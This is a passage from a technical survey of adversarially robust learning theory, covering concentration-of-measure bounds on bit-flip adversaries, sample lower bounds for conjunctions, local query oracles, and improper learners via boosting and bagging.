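Reducing the initial error helps little. For n = 10,000, an error of one in a million grows to one half with about 240 bit flips, and an error of one in a trillion with about 350. For an initial error μ, the general bound is √(n ln(1/μ)/2) flips, which grows only with the square root of ln(1/μ).

### Conjunctions expand much faster

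Among error regions of a given size, a Hamming ball is the hardest for the adversary to reach. Suppose instead that the target is a conjunction of seven variables and the classifier always outputs 0. The error is again just under 1%, but the adversary can reach the error region from half of all inputs with at most three flips, and from every input with at most seven, however large n is.

Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar result for any two different monotone conjunctions. If the shorter one has s variables, an adversary can always make them disagree with at most s + 1 flips. The adversary sets all s variables to 1, which makes the shorter conjunction true, and sets a variable that appears only in the longer one to 0. The average number of flips needed is at least s/16.

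Two learners can both have acceptably low ordinary error and still differ in robustness. The 2018 experiments tested elimination and Valiant's swapping algorithm, which improves a conjunction by adding, removing or exchanging one variable at a time. With ε = 0.01, the swapping algorithm's hypotheses never have more than eight variables. If the target has 50 variables, an eight-variable hypothesis is wrong on at most 0.4% of inputs, but the adversary needs only about four flips on average to cause an error, compared with about 25 against elimination.

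### Other distributions

The isoperimetric inequality gives exact answers but covers only the uniform distribution. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) replaces it with concentration, a weaker property that many distributions share. Let α(b) be the largest probability, over all sets of probability at least 1/2, that a random input is more than b flips away from the set. If a classifier's error is larger than α(b), an adversary can raise it above 1/2 with at most b flips per input.

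To see why, suppose b flips raised the error to at most 1/2. The inputs from which the adversary fails would then have probability at least 1/2, so the set of strings within b flips of them would have probability at least 1 − α(b). This is more than 1 minus the original error, so the set would contain a string in the error region. The adversary could then reach the error region from an input where it fails, which is a contradiction. Once the error exceeds 1/2, another b′ flips raise it to at least 1 − α(b′), by the definition of α.

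The argument is useful when α(b) shrinks quickly. In a normal Lévy family, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy, it is at most k₁e^(−k₂b²/n) for constants k₁ and k₂, so an adversary needs on the order of √n changes to turn a constant error into an error almost everywhere. Every product distribution on bit strings has this property. So do normally distributed vectors under Euclidean distance, and random permutations when distance is the number of positions in which two permutations differ. (Some papers write 1/√n instead of √n because they rescale distances so that two typical points are about 1 apart.)

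A similar bound holds for any product distribution, but with a worse constant. An inequality of Talagrand's shows that √(n ln(1/(μγ))) flips raise an error of μ to at least 1 − γ. For n = 10,000 and μ = 1%, that is 230 flips to reach an error of one half, about twice the number for the uniform distribution.

These theorems show that a nearby error exists, but an attacker still has to find it. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a polynomial-time attack for product distributions, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends such attacks to any initial error of at least one over a polynomial in n.

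### Nearby errors do not rule out robust learning

All of these results assume a classifier that already makes mistakes, but they don't show that a learner has to produce one. To prove that robust learning is impossible, one must also show that no learner can make its error small enough, which is false for some classes.

A wrong parity disagrees with the target parity on half of all uniform inputs, and flipping one suitable bit of any other input also produces a disagreement, so no error region could expand faster. But slightly more than n examples are usually enough to find the target parity exactly, which leaves no error region for an adversary to expand.

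With majorities, the mistakes can be smaller. Two majorities of 1,001 bits each that share 1,000 bits disagree on only 1.3% of uniform inputs, yet an adversary can reach a disagreement from half of all inputs with at most 11 flips. But any two different majorities on n bits disagree on at least about 0.4/√n of all inputs, because their Fourier coefficients differ by a minimum amount. For n = 10,000, this is 0.4%, so a learner soon sees such a mistake in the data and can again find the target exactly.

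Two different conjunctions can disagree on a very small fraction of inputs. Under the uniform distribution, x1 ∧ … ∧ x26 and x1 ∧ … ∧ x27 disagree on one input in 134 million, and longer pairs disagree even less often. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) used this to prove a lower bound on the number of examples a robust learner needs. Their theorem requires an input distribution from a normal Lévy family and a class that contains pairs of functions with disagreements of every size, down to exponentially small ones.

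The proof has three steps, shown here for a million examples on 10,000 bits.

1. Choose two functions that disagree so rarely that the sample probably misses every disagreement. For the conjunctions of 26 and 27 variables, a million examples miss them all with probability above 99%.
2. Choose the target by a coin toss. Wherever the two functions disagree, the hypothesis must be wrong about one of them, so its error against at least one is no less than half of 2^(−27), or about 4 × 10^(−9). The coin picks such a target with probability at least 1/2.
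3. Expand this error. By the isoperimetric inequality, about 290 flips raise it to one half and about 405 raise it to 99%.

In general, m examples leave an error of order 1/m, which an adversary can expand to almost all inputs by flipping on the order of √(n ln m) bits. Solving for m shows that a learner needs at least 2^(aρ²/n) examples to withstand ρ flips. This bound holds even if the learner only has to keep its robust risk below 90% and may fail 49% of the time. For some classes, including halfspaces through the origin with normally distributed real inputs, it applies to at least half of all targets.

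The bound outgrows every polynomial only if ρ grows faster than √(n log n). Diochnos and colleagues left the exact threshold open. For monotone conjunctions it is much lower, at log n, because their error regions expand much faster than a ball does. In the example above, the general argument rules out a learner with a million examples only if the adversary can make hundreds of flips, although ten flips are enough to keep that learner from reaching ε = δ = 0.1.

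More data no longer helps if the adversary can also delete training examples. It removes every example on which the two functions disagree and leaves the rest correctly labeled, so the learner can never tell the functions apart. With conjunctions of 19 and 20 variables, the adversary deletes about one example in a million. About 245 bit flips per input then cause errors on half of all inputs for at least one of the two targets.

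### Do real data concentrate?

Real data may form clusters far apart. Suppose each of 10,000 bits is 1 with probability 1/4 in harmless apps and 3/4 in malicious ones, independently of the others, and half of all apps are malicious. Harmless apps then have about 2,500 ones and malicious apps about 7,500. A classifier that is wrong exactly on strings with more than 5,000 ones has an error of 1/2, but an adversary must flip about 2,500 bits of a typical harmless app to cause an error, far more than √n = 100. This distribution is log-Lipschitz with α = 3, so the log-Lipschitz condition does not guarantee concentration.

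In other cases, such as inputs that are long lists of rare features, concentration holds but is not useful. If the 10,000 bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 1/1,000, two random inputs differ in only about 20 bits. A guarantee that some error lies within 230 flips is then useless, since that many flips could turn almost any input into any other.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure concentration directly for images. They looked for sets of images that hold a given share of a dataset but grow as little as possible. To do this, they covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. A single slow-growing region shows that concentration alone does not force a high robust risk, but it doesn't show how to train a classifier with that error region.

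They found such regions in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its range, a region with 5.94% of the test images grew to only 18.13%. When changes were instead limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.49, a region with 5.14% of the images grew to 5.83%. They also compared their regions with a 2018 classifier trained to resist attacks.

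| Dataset and largest change per pixel | | Error before the attack | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained classifier | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| | Region found by search | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | Trained classifier | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| | Region found by search | 1.35% | 8.28% |

The classifier was close to the best region the search had found on the digits, but concentration could not explain its weakness on the photographs. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) strengthened this conclusion by searching among halfspaces instead of boxes. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this search found regions that stay below 7% after expansion, compared with 18% for the earlier method.

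Part of the difference from the hypercube comes from how these studies limit the adversary. The adversary may change every pixel, but each only slightly, so a region that depends only on one pixel's brightness hardly grows. Prescott and colleagues proved that if pixel values are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, regions of this kind grow the slowest. If each value may change by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, a region of 1% grows to only 1.3%, however many pixels there are. Independent bits do concentrate under Hamming distance, so the image measurements don't show how much a set of malware feature lists would grow under bit flips.

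Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, raised a different objection, that the slowest-growing region may consist of images that any sensible classifier gets right. For example, if two classes form overlapping clouds of points, the slowest-growing small region lies at the far edge of one cloud, where every point has the same label. Real classifiers make most of their mistakes where the clouds overlap.

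They therefore searched only regions where people disagree about the labels. Each image's score was 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% choose "cat", the official label, and 20% choose "dog", the score is 0.5. A region's average score had to be roughly as high as that of the images that leading classifiers got wrong. With this restriction, the estimated limit on robustness for CIFAR-10 was much lower, so ambiguous images may explain more of the classifiers' weakness than concentration does. But the required score is based on the mistakes of existing classifiers, so the estimate does not apply to a future classifier whose mistakes are on less ambiguous images.

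## Does it help to query labels near the training data?

Conjunctions of 26 and 27 variables disagree so rarely that a million random examples usually miss every disagreement. A learner that can choose which strings to have labelled doesn't have to wait for a rare example to appear. Such queries make many classes robustly learnable under every distribution, but only if the learner can make the right kind of query and search as far from its examples as the adversary can change them.

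Theorists call the source of the answers an oracle. They study two kinds of question, and the learner may ask them only during training.

- In a λ-local membership query, the learner names a string z within λ flips of a training example, and the oracle returns the true label c(z).
- In a λ-local equivalence query, the learner names a training example x and a hypothesis h. The oracle either confirms that h matches the target c on the whole ball of radius λ around x or returns a counterexample, a string z in the ball with h(z) ≠ c(z).

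Suppose the target is x1 ∧ x3, the hypothesis is x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3, and 11100 is a training example. A membership query for 10100 returns 1, so x2 cannot be in the target, but the learner has to guess that 10100 is the string to query. An equivalence query at 11100 with λ = 1 removes the guesswork, because the oracle returns 10100, the only string within Hamming distance 1 of 11100 on which the two functions disagree.

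Awasthi and colleagues introduced local membership queries for ordinary learning, and Gourdeau and colleagues added local equivalence queries to study robustness in the exact-in-the-ball sense.

### Asking for one label at a time

With membership queries, a learner can identify any parity from a single example. It flips each bit of the example in turn and asks for the new label, which changes exactly when the flipped bit is in the target parity. This takes n queries with λ = 1 and works under every distribution, including those with duplicated features, where random examples alone are not enough.

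In ordinary learning, local membership queries mostly save computing time. Awasthi and colleagues used queries within order log n flips of the training data to learn polynomial-size decision trees in polynomial time when the bits are independent and not too biased. Gourdeau suggests that this could lead to a fast robust learner for trees. However, the algorithm fits a polynomial, and the theorem that bounds the robust risk of trees requires the hypothesis to be a tree too. Without assumptions on the distribution, local queries save less time. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) proves that for several rich classes, including ORs of ANDs of any length, even queries up to n^0.99 flips away do not help, because any fast learner that used them could be turned into a fast learner without queries.

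Conjunctions are hard to learn robustly because the learner lacks information, and membership queries add little. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) membership queries are not enough to robustly learn conjunctions, which may contain negated bits, under the uniform distribution, whatever the query radius.

To see why, let ρ = 10 and choose two separate blocks of 20 bits. In each block, pick a random conjunction that uses all 20 bits, each either plain or negated. There are 2^20 choices per block, so there are 2^40 pairs. A coin toss decides which conjunction of the pair is the target.

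Any string satisfies exactly one of the 2^20 conjunctions in each block. If its label is 0, the learner can rule out at most those two conjunctions, and only about one pair in 524,000 contains either of them. After 100,000 examples and queries in total, at least 81% of the pairs are still possible. So with probability at least 0.81, every label has been 0 and would have been 0 for either conjunction in the pair, and the labels give no information about the coin toss. The two conjunctions have a robust risk of 0.83 against each other, so the learner's expected risk is at least 0.81 × 0.83/2, or about 0.34.

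The robustness threshold of conjunctions therefore remains log n, and the same limit applies to decision lists and halfspaces, which include them.

The proof does not cover monotone conjunctions, because only one monotone conjunction uses all the bits of a given block. Gourdeau and colleagues asked whether monotone conjunctions can be learned with fewer queries. A short calculation done for this report suggests that the answer depends on the radius λ. If λ = n, the learner can query each string that has a single 0 and 1s everywhere else. The label is 0 exactly when the bit set to 0 is in the target conjunction, so n queries identify the target.

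But the string of all 1s is about n/2 flips from a typical uniform example. If λ is n/4, the strings within reach have at most about three quarters of their bits equal to 1. Such a string satisfies a conjunction of 2ρ randomly chosen variables with probability at most about (3/4)^(2ρ). When ρ grows faster than log n, this probability falls below any inverse polynomial in n, so the learner again gets only zeros as labels. The same holds for any λ below cn, where c is a constant less than 1/2.

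### One string in a ball

The difference between the two kinds of query is clearest for singletons, the functions that equal 1 on exactly one string. Suppose the distribution puts all its probability on one 1,000-bit string x, and the target's single positive string is within ten bit flips of x. Any two such targets have robust risk 1 against each other, so the learner has to find the right string. About 2.7 × 10^23 strings are within that distance, and a learner that tests 10^22 of them with membership queries has less than a 4% chance of finding the right one. Gourdeau proves that no polynomial number of membership queries is enough if ρ grows with n, however slowly.

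With equivalence queries and λ = ρ, the same problem is easy under every distribution. The learner submits the hypothesis "always 0" at each training example. If the positive string lies in the ball of radius ρ around one of the examples, the oracle returns it. If not, "always 0" is correct in every ball, and the learner outputs that hypothesis. For ε = δ = 0.1, 22 examples and 22 queries are enough, because if a random ball contained the positive string with probability 0.1 or more, 22 balls would all miss it with probability below 0.1.

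In ordinary learning, random examples can replace equivalence queries, because a hypothesis with a large error soon makes a mistake on one of them. Under robust risk, an input counts as an error if the hypothesis mislabels even one of 10^23 nearby strings, which is too many to check one by one.

### One flip short

Even equivalence queries fail if their radius is smaller than the adversary's budget. Suppose the budget is ρ = 3, the radius is λ = 2 and every training example is the string of all 0s. Let the target be either x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 or x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4. Both conjunctions are 0 on every string with at most two 1s, so no query can distinguish them. But they disagree on the string the adversary gets by flipping the first three bits. Their robust risk against each other is therefore 1, and every learner has an expected robust risk of at least 1/2 for one of them, however many queries it makes.

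Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to any class with two functions that agree on some ball of radius λ but not everywhere. We can build the bad distribution by moving the centre of the ball one bit at a time towards a string on which the functions disagree, and stopping just before the ball includes any such string. The nearest disagreement is then at distance λ + 1 from the centre, where the adversary can reach it but the learner cannot. The result does not apply to parities because, for every string, any two different parities disagree either on that string or on one that differs from it by a single bit.

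A radius larger than ρ can also be a disadvantage. Take the 1,024 dictators x1, …, x1024 with ρ = 1, and again let every example be the string of all 0s. With λ = 1, the learner submits "always 0", and the oracle has to return a string with a single 1, whose position identifies the target. With λ = n, the oracle may return any counterexample. In the worst case, each counterexample leaves half of the remaining dictators possible, so the learner needs at least ten queries. For singletons, the larger radius can be better, since one query with λ = n finds the positive string wherever it is, while a learner using local queries may have to try about 1/ε examples.

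### Learning with a radius equal to the budget

When λ = ρ, the learner can determine with one equivalence query whether an example counts as an error under the exact-in-the-ball risk. It can therefore measure this risk on its own sample, which it could not do with random examples alone.

1. Draw m random examples.
2. Submit the current hypothesis at each example in turn.
3. If the oracle returns a counterexample, correct the hypothesis and check the examples again.
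4. Stop when the oracle confirms the hypothesis at every example.

The resulting hypothesis is robustly consistent, meaning that it makes no mistake anywhere in the balls around the sample points. This is robust empirical risk minimisation, and the learner can always achieve zero risk because the target does.

For a finite class H of possible hypotheses that includes the target, it is enough to take

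m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

The proof is the same as for ordinary learning. A hypothesis with robust risk of at least ε passes the check at one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and at all m with probability at most e^(−εm). Summing over the |H| hypotheses, the probability that any such hypothesis passes all m checks is at most δ.

The bound holds for every distribution and does not depend on ρ. For monotone conjunctions with n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 7,000 examples. Without queries, 108 million examples drawn from the uniform distribution were too few for robust learning against ten bit flips.

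Infinite classes need a different measure of size. Each pair of a target and a hypothesis defines a function that equals 1 on inputs from which the adversary can reach a point where the two disagree. The VC dimension of the set of these functions, called the VC dimension of the robust loss, replaces the ordinary VC dimension in the sample bound. This dimension can shrink as the adversary's budget ρ grows. When ρ = n on the hypercube, each of these functions is constant, so the dimension is 1 and one training example is enough. The learner then has to find the target exactly through queries.

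### Counting the queries

The number of queries depends on how many times the learner has to correct its hypothesis, and online learning theory gives a bound on the number of corrections. In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time and are chosen by an adversary rather than drawn from a distribution. The learner predicts each label, then sees the true one, and tries to limit its total number of mistakes.

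When the target is one of the four dictators x1, x2, x3 and x4 on 4 bits, an adversary can force the learner to make two mistakes. The adversary first presents 1100. Two dictators give 1 and two give 0, so it can declare the opposite of whatever label the learner predicts. It then presents 1010, which separates x1 from x2 and x3 from x4, and again declares the prediction wrong. One dictator fits both labels.

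A Littlestone tree describes such a strategy. Each node is an input, its two branches are the possible labels, and every path from the root to a leaf must fit some function in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete such tree. It is 2 for the four dictators and n for monotone conjunctions on n bits. It is always at least the VC dimension and at most log₂ of the number of functions in the class.

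An adversary can always force this many mistakes, and Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more. For each input, it splits the functions that fit the labels seen so far into groups by the label they give that input, then predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the remaining functions have a Littlestone dimension at least one lower than before.

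Each counterexample is a point that the current hypothesis gets wrong, so the learner can pass it to an online algorithm as a correction. Each correction may make the hypothesis fail on examples it had passed, so the learner may have to check all m again. This bounds the number of queries by order m times the Littlestone dimension. For monotone conjunctions with n = 1,000, the bound is about 7 million queries. The Standard Optimal Algorithm can also be very slow, but any online algorithm with a known mistake bound can replace it.

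Elimination does much better on conjunctions. Its hypothesis errs only by outputting 0 when the true label is 1, so every counterexample is a positive string that removes at least one variable. These deletions never create new mistakes, so an example that has passed once needs no second check.

In the earlier sample of four examples, the hypothesis was x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 and the target was x1 ∧ x3. With ρ = 1, a query at 11110 returns 10110, which removes x2 from the hypothesis. Four more queries confirm the revised hypothesis at all four examples.

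For monotone conjunctions, m + n queries are enough, and m + 2n are enough if bits may be negated. The algorithm runs in polynomial time. For n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, it uses about 8,000 queries in the monotone case.

Some dependence on n is unavoidable. Gourdeau proves that for some distribution, the expected number of queries is at least on the order of the restricted Littlestone dimension, which is defined using only trees whose inputs all lie within ρ flips of the root. Monotone conjunctions can label the strings with a single 0 in every possible way, and these strings are all within two flips of one another. For ρ ≥ 2, a learner of monotone conjunctions on 1,000 bits may therefore need about 500 queries on average, even if it knows the distribution.

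**Halfspaces.** Gourdeau and colleagues use an online algorithm called Winnow for halfspaces with integer weights. It keeps a positive weight for each bit and, after a mistake, multiplies or divides the weights of the bits that are 1 in the counterexample. To allow for negative weights, it treats the negation of each bit as an extra input. Let W be a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For 3x1 − 2x3 + x5 ≥ 2, this sum is 8. Winnow makes at most on the order of W² log n mistakes, so the learner needs

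m = O((1/ε)(n + min{n, W} log(W + n) + log(1/δ)))

examples and on the order of m W² log n queries.

The general bounds also cover halfspaces with huge weights if computing time is ignored. There are at most 2^(n²) halfspaces on n bits, so the Littlestone dimension is at most n², and the number of examples is of order n²/ε. Polynomially many examples and queries are therefore enough to learn all halfspaces, against any budget and under any distribution. Without queries, polynomially many examples are not enough if the budget grows faster than √(log n), even under the uniform distribution. For the two halfspaces on 4,099 bits that are rarely distinguishable from random examples, an equivalence query with λ = 15 at the first example would almost always reveal the difference.

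### Real-valued inputs

The query bounds fail for real-valued inputs. Consider threshold functions on the interval from 0 to 1, which output 1 when x is at least some number a. The adversary can repeatedly present the midpoint of the interval where a might still lie and declare the learner's prediction wrong. This halving can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If the adversary's budget lets it cross the boundary between the labels, no finite number of equivalence queries is enough in the worst case.

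Halfspaces avoid this problem only if every point that the adversary can reach is some distance from the boundary. Gourdeau and colleagues first claimed that it was enough for the training inputs to keep this distance, but later corrected the claim with a simple example. Let the inputs be −1 and 1, each with probability 1/2, and let the true label change at 0. Both inputs are at distance 1 from the boundary, but an adversary with a budget of 3/2 can move either one across it and produce endless counterexamples close to 0.

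Their other solution is to limit the adversary's precision. An adversary of precision τ may return a point z only if the hypothesis and the target are each constant on the ball of radius τ around z, and disagree there. The halving then can't continue forever. For thresholds between 0 and 1 with τ = 0.001, the best online algorithm makes at most eight mistakes.

For halfspaces in n dimensions, the learner can use the Perceptron, which adds each misclassified positive point to its weights and subtracts each misclassified negative one. If all points the adversary can reach have length at most B, the Perceptron makes at most B²/τ² mistakes, which is 10,000 when B = 10 and τ = 0.1. When the adversary's budget is measured in Euclidean distance, the learner uses on the order of (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples, though Gourdeau considers the n³ term loose.

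Limiting precision can also make the problem trivial. On the hypercube, a parity on a non-empty list of variables gives both labels within every ball of radius 1. An adversary of precision 1 could therefore never return a counterexample when the target is such a parity, and any hypothesis would count as robust.

### The perfect attack oracle

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) use a similar oracle for the constant-in-the-ball risk in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, where the learner does not know which perturbations the adversary can make. Their perfect attack oracle takes a classifier h and a labelled example (x, y). It either confirms that h outputs y on every permitted perturbation of x or returns a permitted perturbation that h labels differently.

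An equivalence query compares h with the target's output at each nearby point, while the perfect attack oracle compares h with the label of the original point. Suppose the learner has found the target x1 ∧ x3 exactly and submits it at 11100 with a budget of one flip. An equivalence query confirms it. The perfect attack oracle returns 01100 or 11000, because the target outputs 0 there and the label of 11100 is 1. A learner that treated this as a correction would change a hypothesis that was already correct.

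If the learner knows the permitted changes, it can in principle simulate the perfect attack oracle using only y and its own hypothesis, so the oracle just saves computing time. An equivalence query, however, always supplies information about the target that the learner could not compute.

The methods for using them are nearly the same. Montasser and colleagues assume that some function in the class has zero constant-in-the-ball risk, and run an online algorithm over the sample until every example passes. This takes on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where L is the Littlestone dimension, and L times as many calls. The number of examples a second algorithm needs does not depend on L, but its number of calls is exponential in the VC dimension. For comparison, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* shows that a learner that knows the permitted changes needs no more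 examples, up to constant factors, than ordinary learning does in the worst case.

If the learner doesn't know the permitted changes, a finite Littlestone dimension is necessary and sufficient. Thresholds on N points have VC dimension 1, yet a learner needs on the order of log N calls even if it knows the data distribution, because it has to work out which changes the adversary can make. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm for halfspaces, based on the ellipsoid method from optimisation, that works for many kinds of perturbation.

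### Could anyone build such an oracle?

The closest practical counterpart to the oracle is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own classifier and train it on the altered inputs that fool it. Gourdeau and colleagues describe their oracle as a form of adversarial training. In practice, however, the attack isn't guaranteed to find every mistake, and developers don't have the true labels of the altered inputs.

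A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is right throughout a ball, because standard attacks on neural networks can miss mistakes. One such attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Checking one Android app against only two flips could mean searching about a trillion strings. The small query counts in the theorems do not include this search time, because each answer counts as one query however long the search takes.

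Montasser and colleagues therefore also study imperfect attacks. If the classifier later faces the same attack used in training, and that attack does not adapt, then low error against it requires only roughly as many examples and calls to the attack as a constant multiple of the Littlestone dimension. This guarantee does not cover a different or stronger attack. Ordinary adversarial training has no such guarantee even against the same attack. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* cites experiments in which networks resisted attacks on the training data but not on new data.

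Labels are also a difficulty, because adversarial training normally gives an altered input the label of the original. This makes the attack an approximation of the perfect attack oracle, and it can replace an equivalence query only where the change preserves the true label. In other cases, someone has to examine the altered input to get its true label. Awasthi and colleagues imagined a doctor who can label one altered patient record. To answer an equivalence query, the doctor would have to check every altered record within the adversary's reach, which is a much larger task.

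Malware is a more favourable case because real attackers want their altered programs to remain malicious. The defender therefore knows the label of a successful attack and only has to discover that it happened. Montasser and colleagues model this with a learner that updates its classifier after every successful attack. If some function in the class resists all permitted changes, even an attacker who knows the current classifier succeeds at most as many times as the Littlestone dimension of the class. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) studies a related game in which the learner sees only the altered input and has to predict the label of the original. It defines a version of the Littlestone dimension that accounts for the permitted changes and proves that this dimension equals the best possible number of mistakes.

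For monotone conjunctions on 1,000 bits, the ordinary Littlestone dimension allows up to 1,000 successful attacks before the classifier is safe. The defender must also notice each attack, because the classifier can't learn from one that is missed.

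## How much data is needed if the label only has to stay constant?

Under the constant-in-the-ball risk, an altered input keeps the label of the original, so a learner can count its own robust errors on the training sample without an oracle. It must also make few robust errors on new inputs. Until 2026, the best general bound on the number of examples needed to ensure this could grow exponentially with the VC dimension d. Two papers then proved that order d/ε examples are enough, as in ordinary learning, whatever changes the adversary can make.

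These results hold for any perturbation map U, which gives for each input x the set U(x) of inputs the adversary can turn x into. For example, U(x) could be the Hamming ball of radius ρ around x, or U could let a malware author add features but not remove them. The learner knows U. A classifier makes a robust error on an example (x, y) if it outputs a label other than y on at least one input in U(x). In the realizable setting, some function in the class has robust risk 0.

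### Why fitting the sample can fail

The obvious method is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which picks the function in the class with the fewest robust errors on the sample. In ordinary learning, the corresponding rule works for every class of finite VC dimension. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that RERM and every other proper learner fail for some classes of VC dimension 1.

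A small version of their construction fits on 6 bits, with an adversary who can flip one. Take six strings, any two of which differ in at least three bits:

000000, 111000, 001110, 100011, 010101, 110110.

The balls of radius 1 around these centres do not overlap. The class has 15 functions, one for each pair of centres. Each function outputs 0 on one neighbour of each centre in its pair and 1 on every other string. Each centre belongs to five pairs and has six neighbours, so we can give each of its five functions a different neighbour. No two functions then output 0 on the same string.

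The VC dimension is 1. To label two strings in all four ways, the class would need one function that outputs 0 on both and another that outputs 0 only on the first. But no two functions in the class output 0 on the same string.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over four of the six centres, chosen at random, and all have label 1. The function for the two unused centres has robust risk 0. Any other function makes a robust error on at least one of the four, because the adversary can move that centre to a neighbour where the function outputs 0.

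Suppose the learner gets two examples. It should output the function for the two unused centres, but the examples show it at most two centres and give no information about which of the others are in use. On average, at least one of the two centres for the function it picks is in use, so its expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

The general construction has 3m centres and one function for every set of m centres. For each function, the inputs are spread over the other 2m centres. A proper learner with m examples again has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4. With ten flips on 1,000 bits, the balls are large enough for m = 30, which gives 90 centres and about 6.7 × 10^23 functions. To make proper learners fail at every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such classes over real-valued inputs into a single class, which still has VC dimension 1.

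The VC dimension measures the variety of ways functions can label given strings. RERM must also distinguish the sets of examples on which functions make robust errors, and there can be far more of these sets than labelings. The VC dimension of the robust loss measures the variety of these sets, and it is at least m in this construction.

On the hypercube, the extra data needed is limited because the balls are finite. If U(x) never has more than k elements, a bound of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour shows that on the order of (d log k)/ε examples are enough for RERM, up to further logarithmic factors. For ten flips on 1,000 bits, the natural logarithm of k is about 54. Proper learners cannot always avoid a factor of log k. For the class with 90 centres, the general bound for finite classes guarantees that RERM succeeds with fewer than 600 examples when ε = δ = 0.1.

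An improper learner can easily succeed by taking a majority vote among any three of the 15 functions. No two of the 15 output 0 on the same string, so the vote outputs 1 everywhere. It has robust risk 0, although it isn't in the class and each of the three functions may be wrong near two of the centres.

### The first improper learner

The same 2019 paper has a learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension by building such a vote in four steps.

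1. Run RERM on small subsets of the sample, each with on the order of d examples.
2. Treat every perturbation of every training example as an example of its own, with the label of the original.
3. Combine the functions from step 1 by boosting. This method adds functions one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier functions got wrong. It stops when at least 5/9 of the functions are right on each perturbed example.
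4. Keep a smaller number of these functions whose majority is still right on all of them.

The number of functions the learner must keep depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and functions. It is the size of the largest set of functions in the class whose values take every possible combination as the input varies. For example, the 1,023 dictators x1, …, x1023 on 1,023 bits have VC dimension 9, because labelling ten strings in every possible way would take 1,024 functions. But their dual VC dimension is 1,023, because their values on a string are its bits, which can form any combination.

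In general, d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and the dictators reach this limit. For any class on n-bit strings, d* is also at most n, because each of the 2^(d*) combinations of values needs a different string and there are only 2^n strings.

The final vote needs on the order of d* functions. Each depends on about d examples, so roughly d·d* examples determine the whole classifier. A classifier that depends on only a few of its training examples cannot easily overfit. If k of the m examples determine it and it makes no robust error on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust risk is at most

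(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

For k = 20, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.9%. With k of order d·d*, the learner needs about d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. This number can be exponential in d, although on n bits it is at most about dn/ε. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the number of examples could grow linearly in d. The method also runs RERM on the order of m^d times.

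### A graph of datasets

In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) asked instead how well the best possible learner can do for a given class and perturbation map. They used a graph to describe how hard the learner's task is. Its vertices are all the labelled datasets of size n on which some function in the class makes no robust error. An edge joins two datasets if they differ in a single example, the two differing examples have opposite labels, and the adversary can turn both examples into the same input z.

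Suppose a learner has seen the n − 1 examples that two such datasets share, and the adversary presents z. The learner cannot determine which of the two originals z came from. Its label for z points the edge towards one dataset, and the label is wrong if the true dataset is the other. A good learner points the edges so that, in every dataset, only a few of the n examples have an edge pointing away from that dataset. If that number is never more than k, the learner's expected robust risk after n − 1 examples is at most k/n.

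The authors then defined a dimension D. It is the largest n for which, in some finite part of the graph, every way the learner can point the edges leaves some dataset with at least n/3 examples that have an edge pointing away. They proved that the number of examples needed is of order D/ε, up to logarithmic factors, so a class is robustly learnable exactly when D is finite.

D can be much smaller than the VC dimension d. Suppose the class contains all functions on n bits and the adversary can flip all n. Only the two constant functions can have robust risk 0, so one example is enough to choose between them, even though d is 2^n. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D is never more than a constant multiple of d.

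### Bagging

Omar Montasser proved this conjecture in August 2026 in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, developing several of the ideas and proofs with the help of ChatGPT Pro and Codex. In September, Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri published an independent proof of the sample bound in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. In the realizable setting, both papers show that

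m = O((d + log(1/δ))/ε)

examples are enough for every perturbation map.

Both learners use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. They run the same algorithm, RERM, on many random parts of the sample and combine the resulting functions by a vote. Montasser draws each part with replacement, so an example can appear more than once or not at all. Hanneke and Shaeiri include each example in a part with probability 1/2.

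A single function makes a robust error on x if it is wrong anywhere in U(x), whereas a vote makes one only if at least half of the functions are wrong at the same point in U(x). RERM's functions may each be wrong somewhere in U(x), as in the 6-bit example, but the vote is still right if they are wrong at different points.

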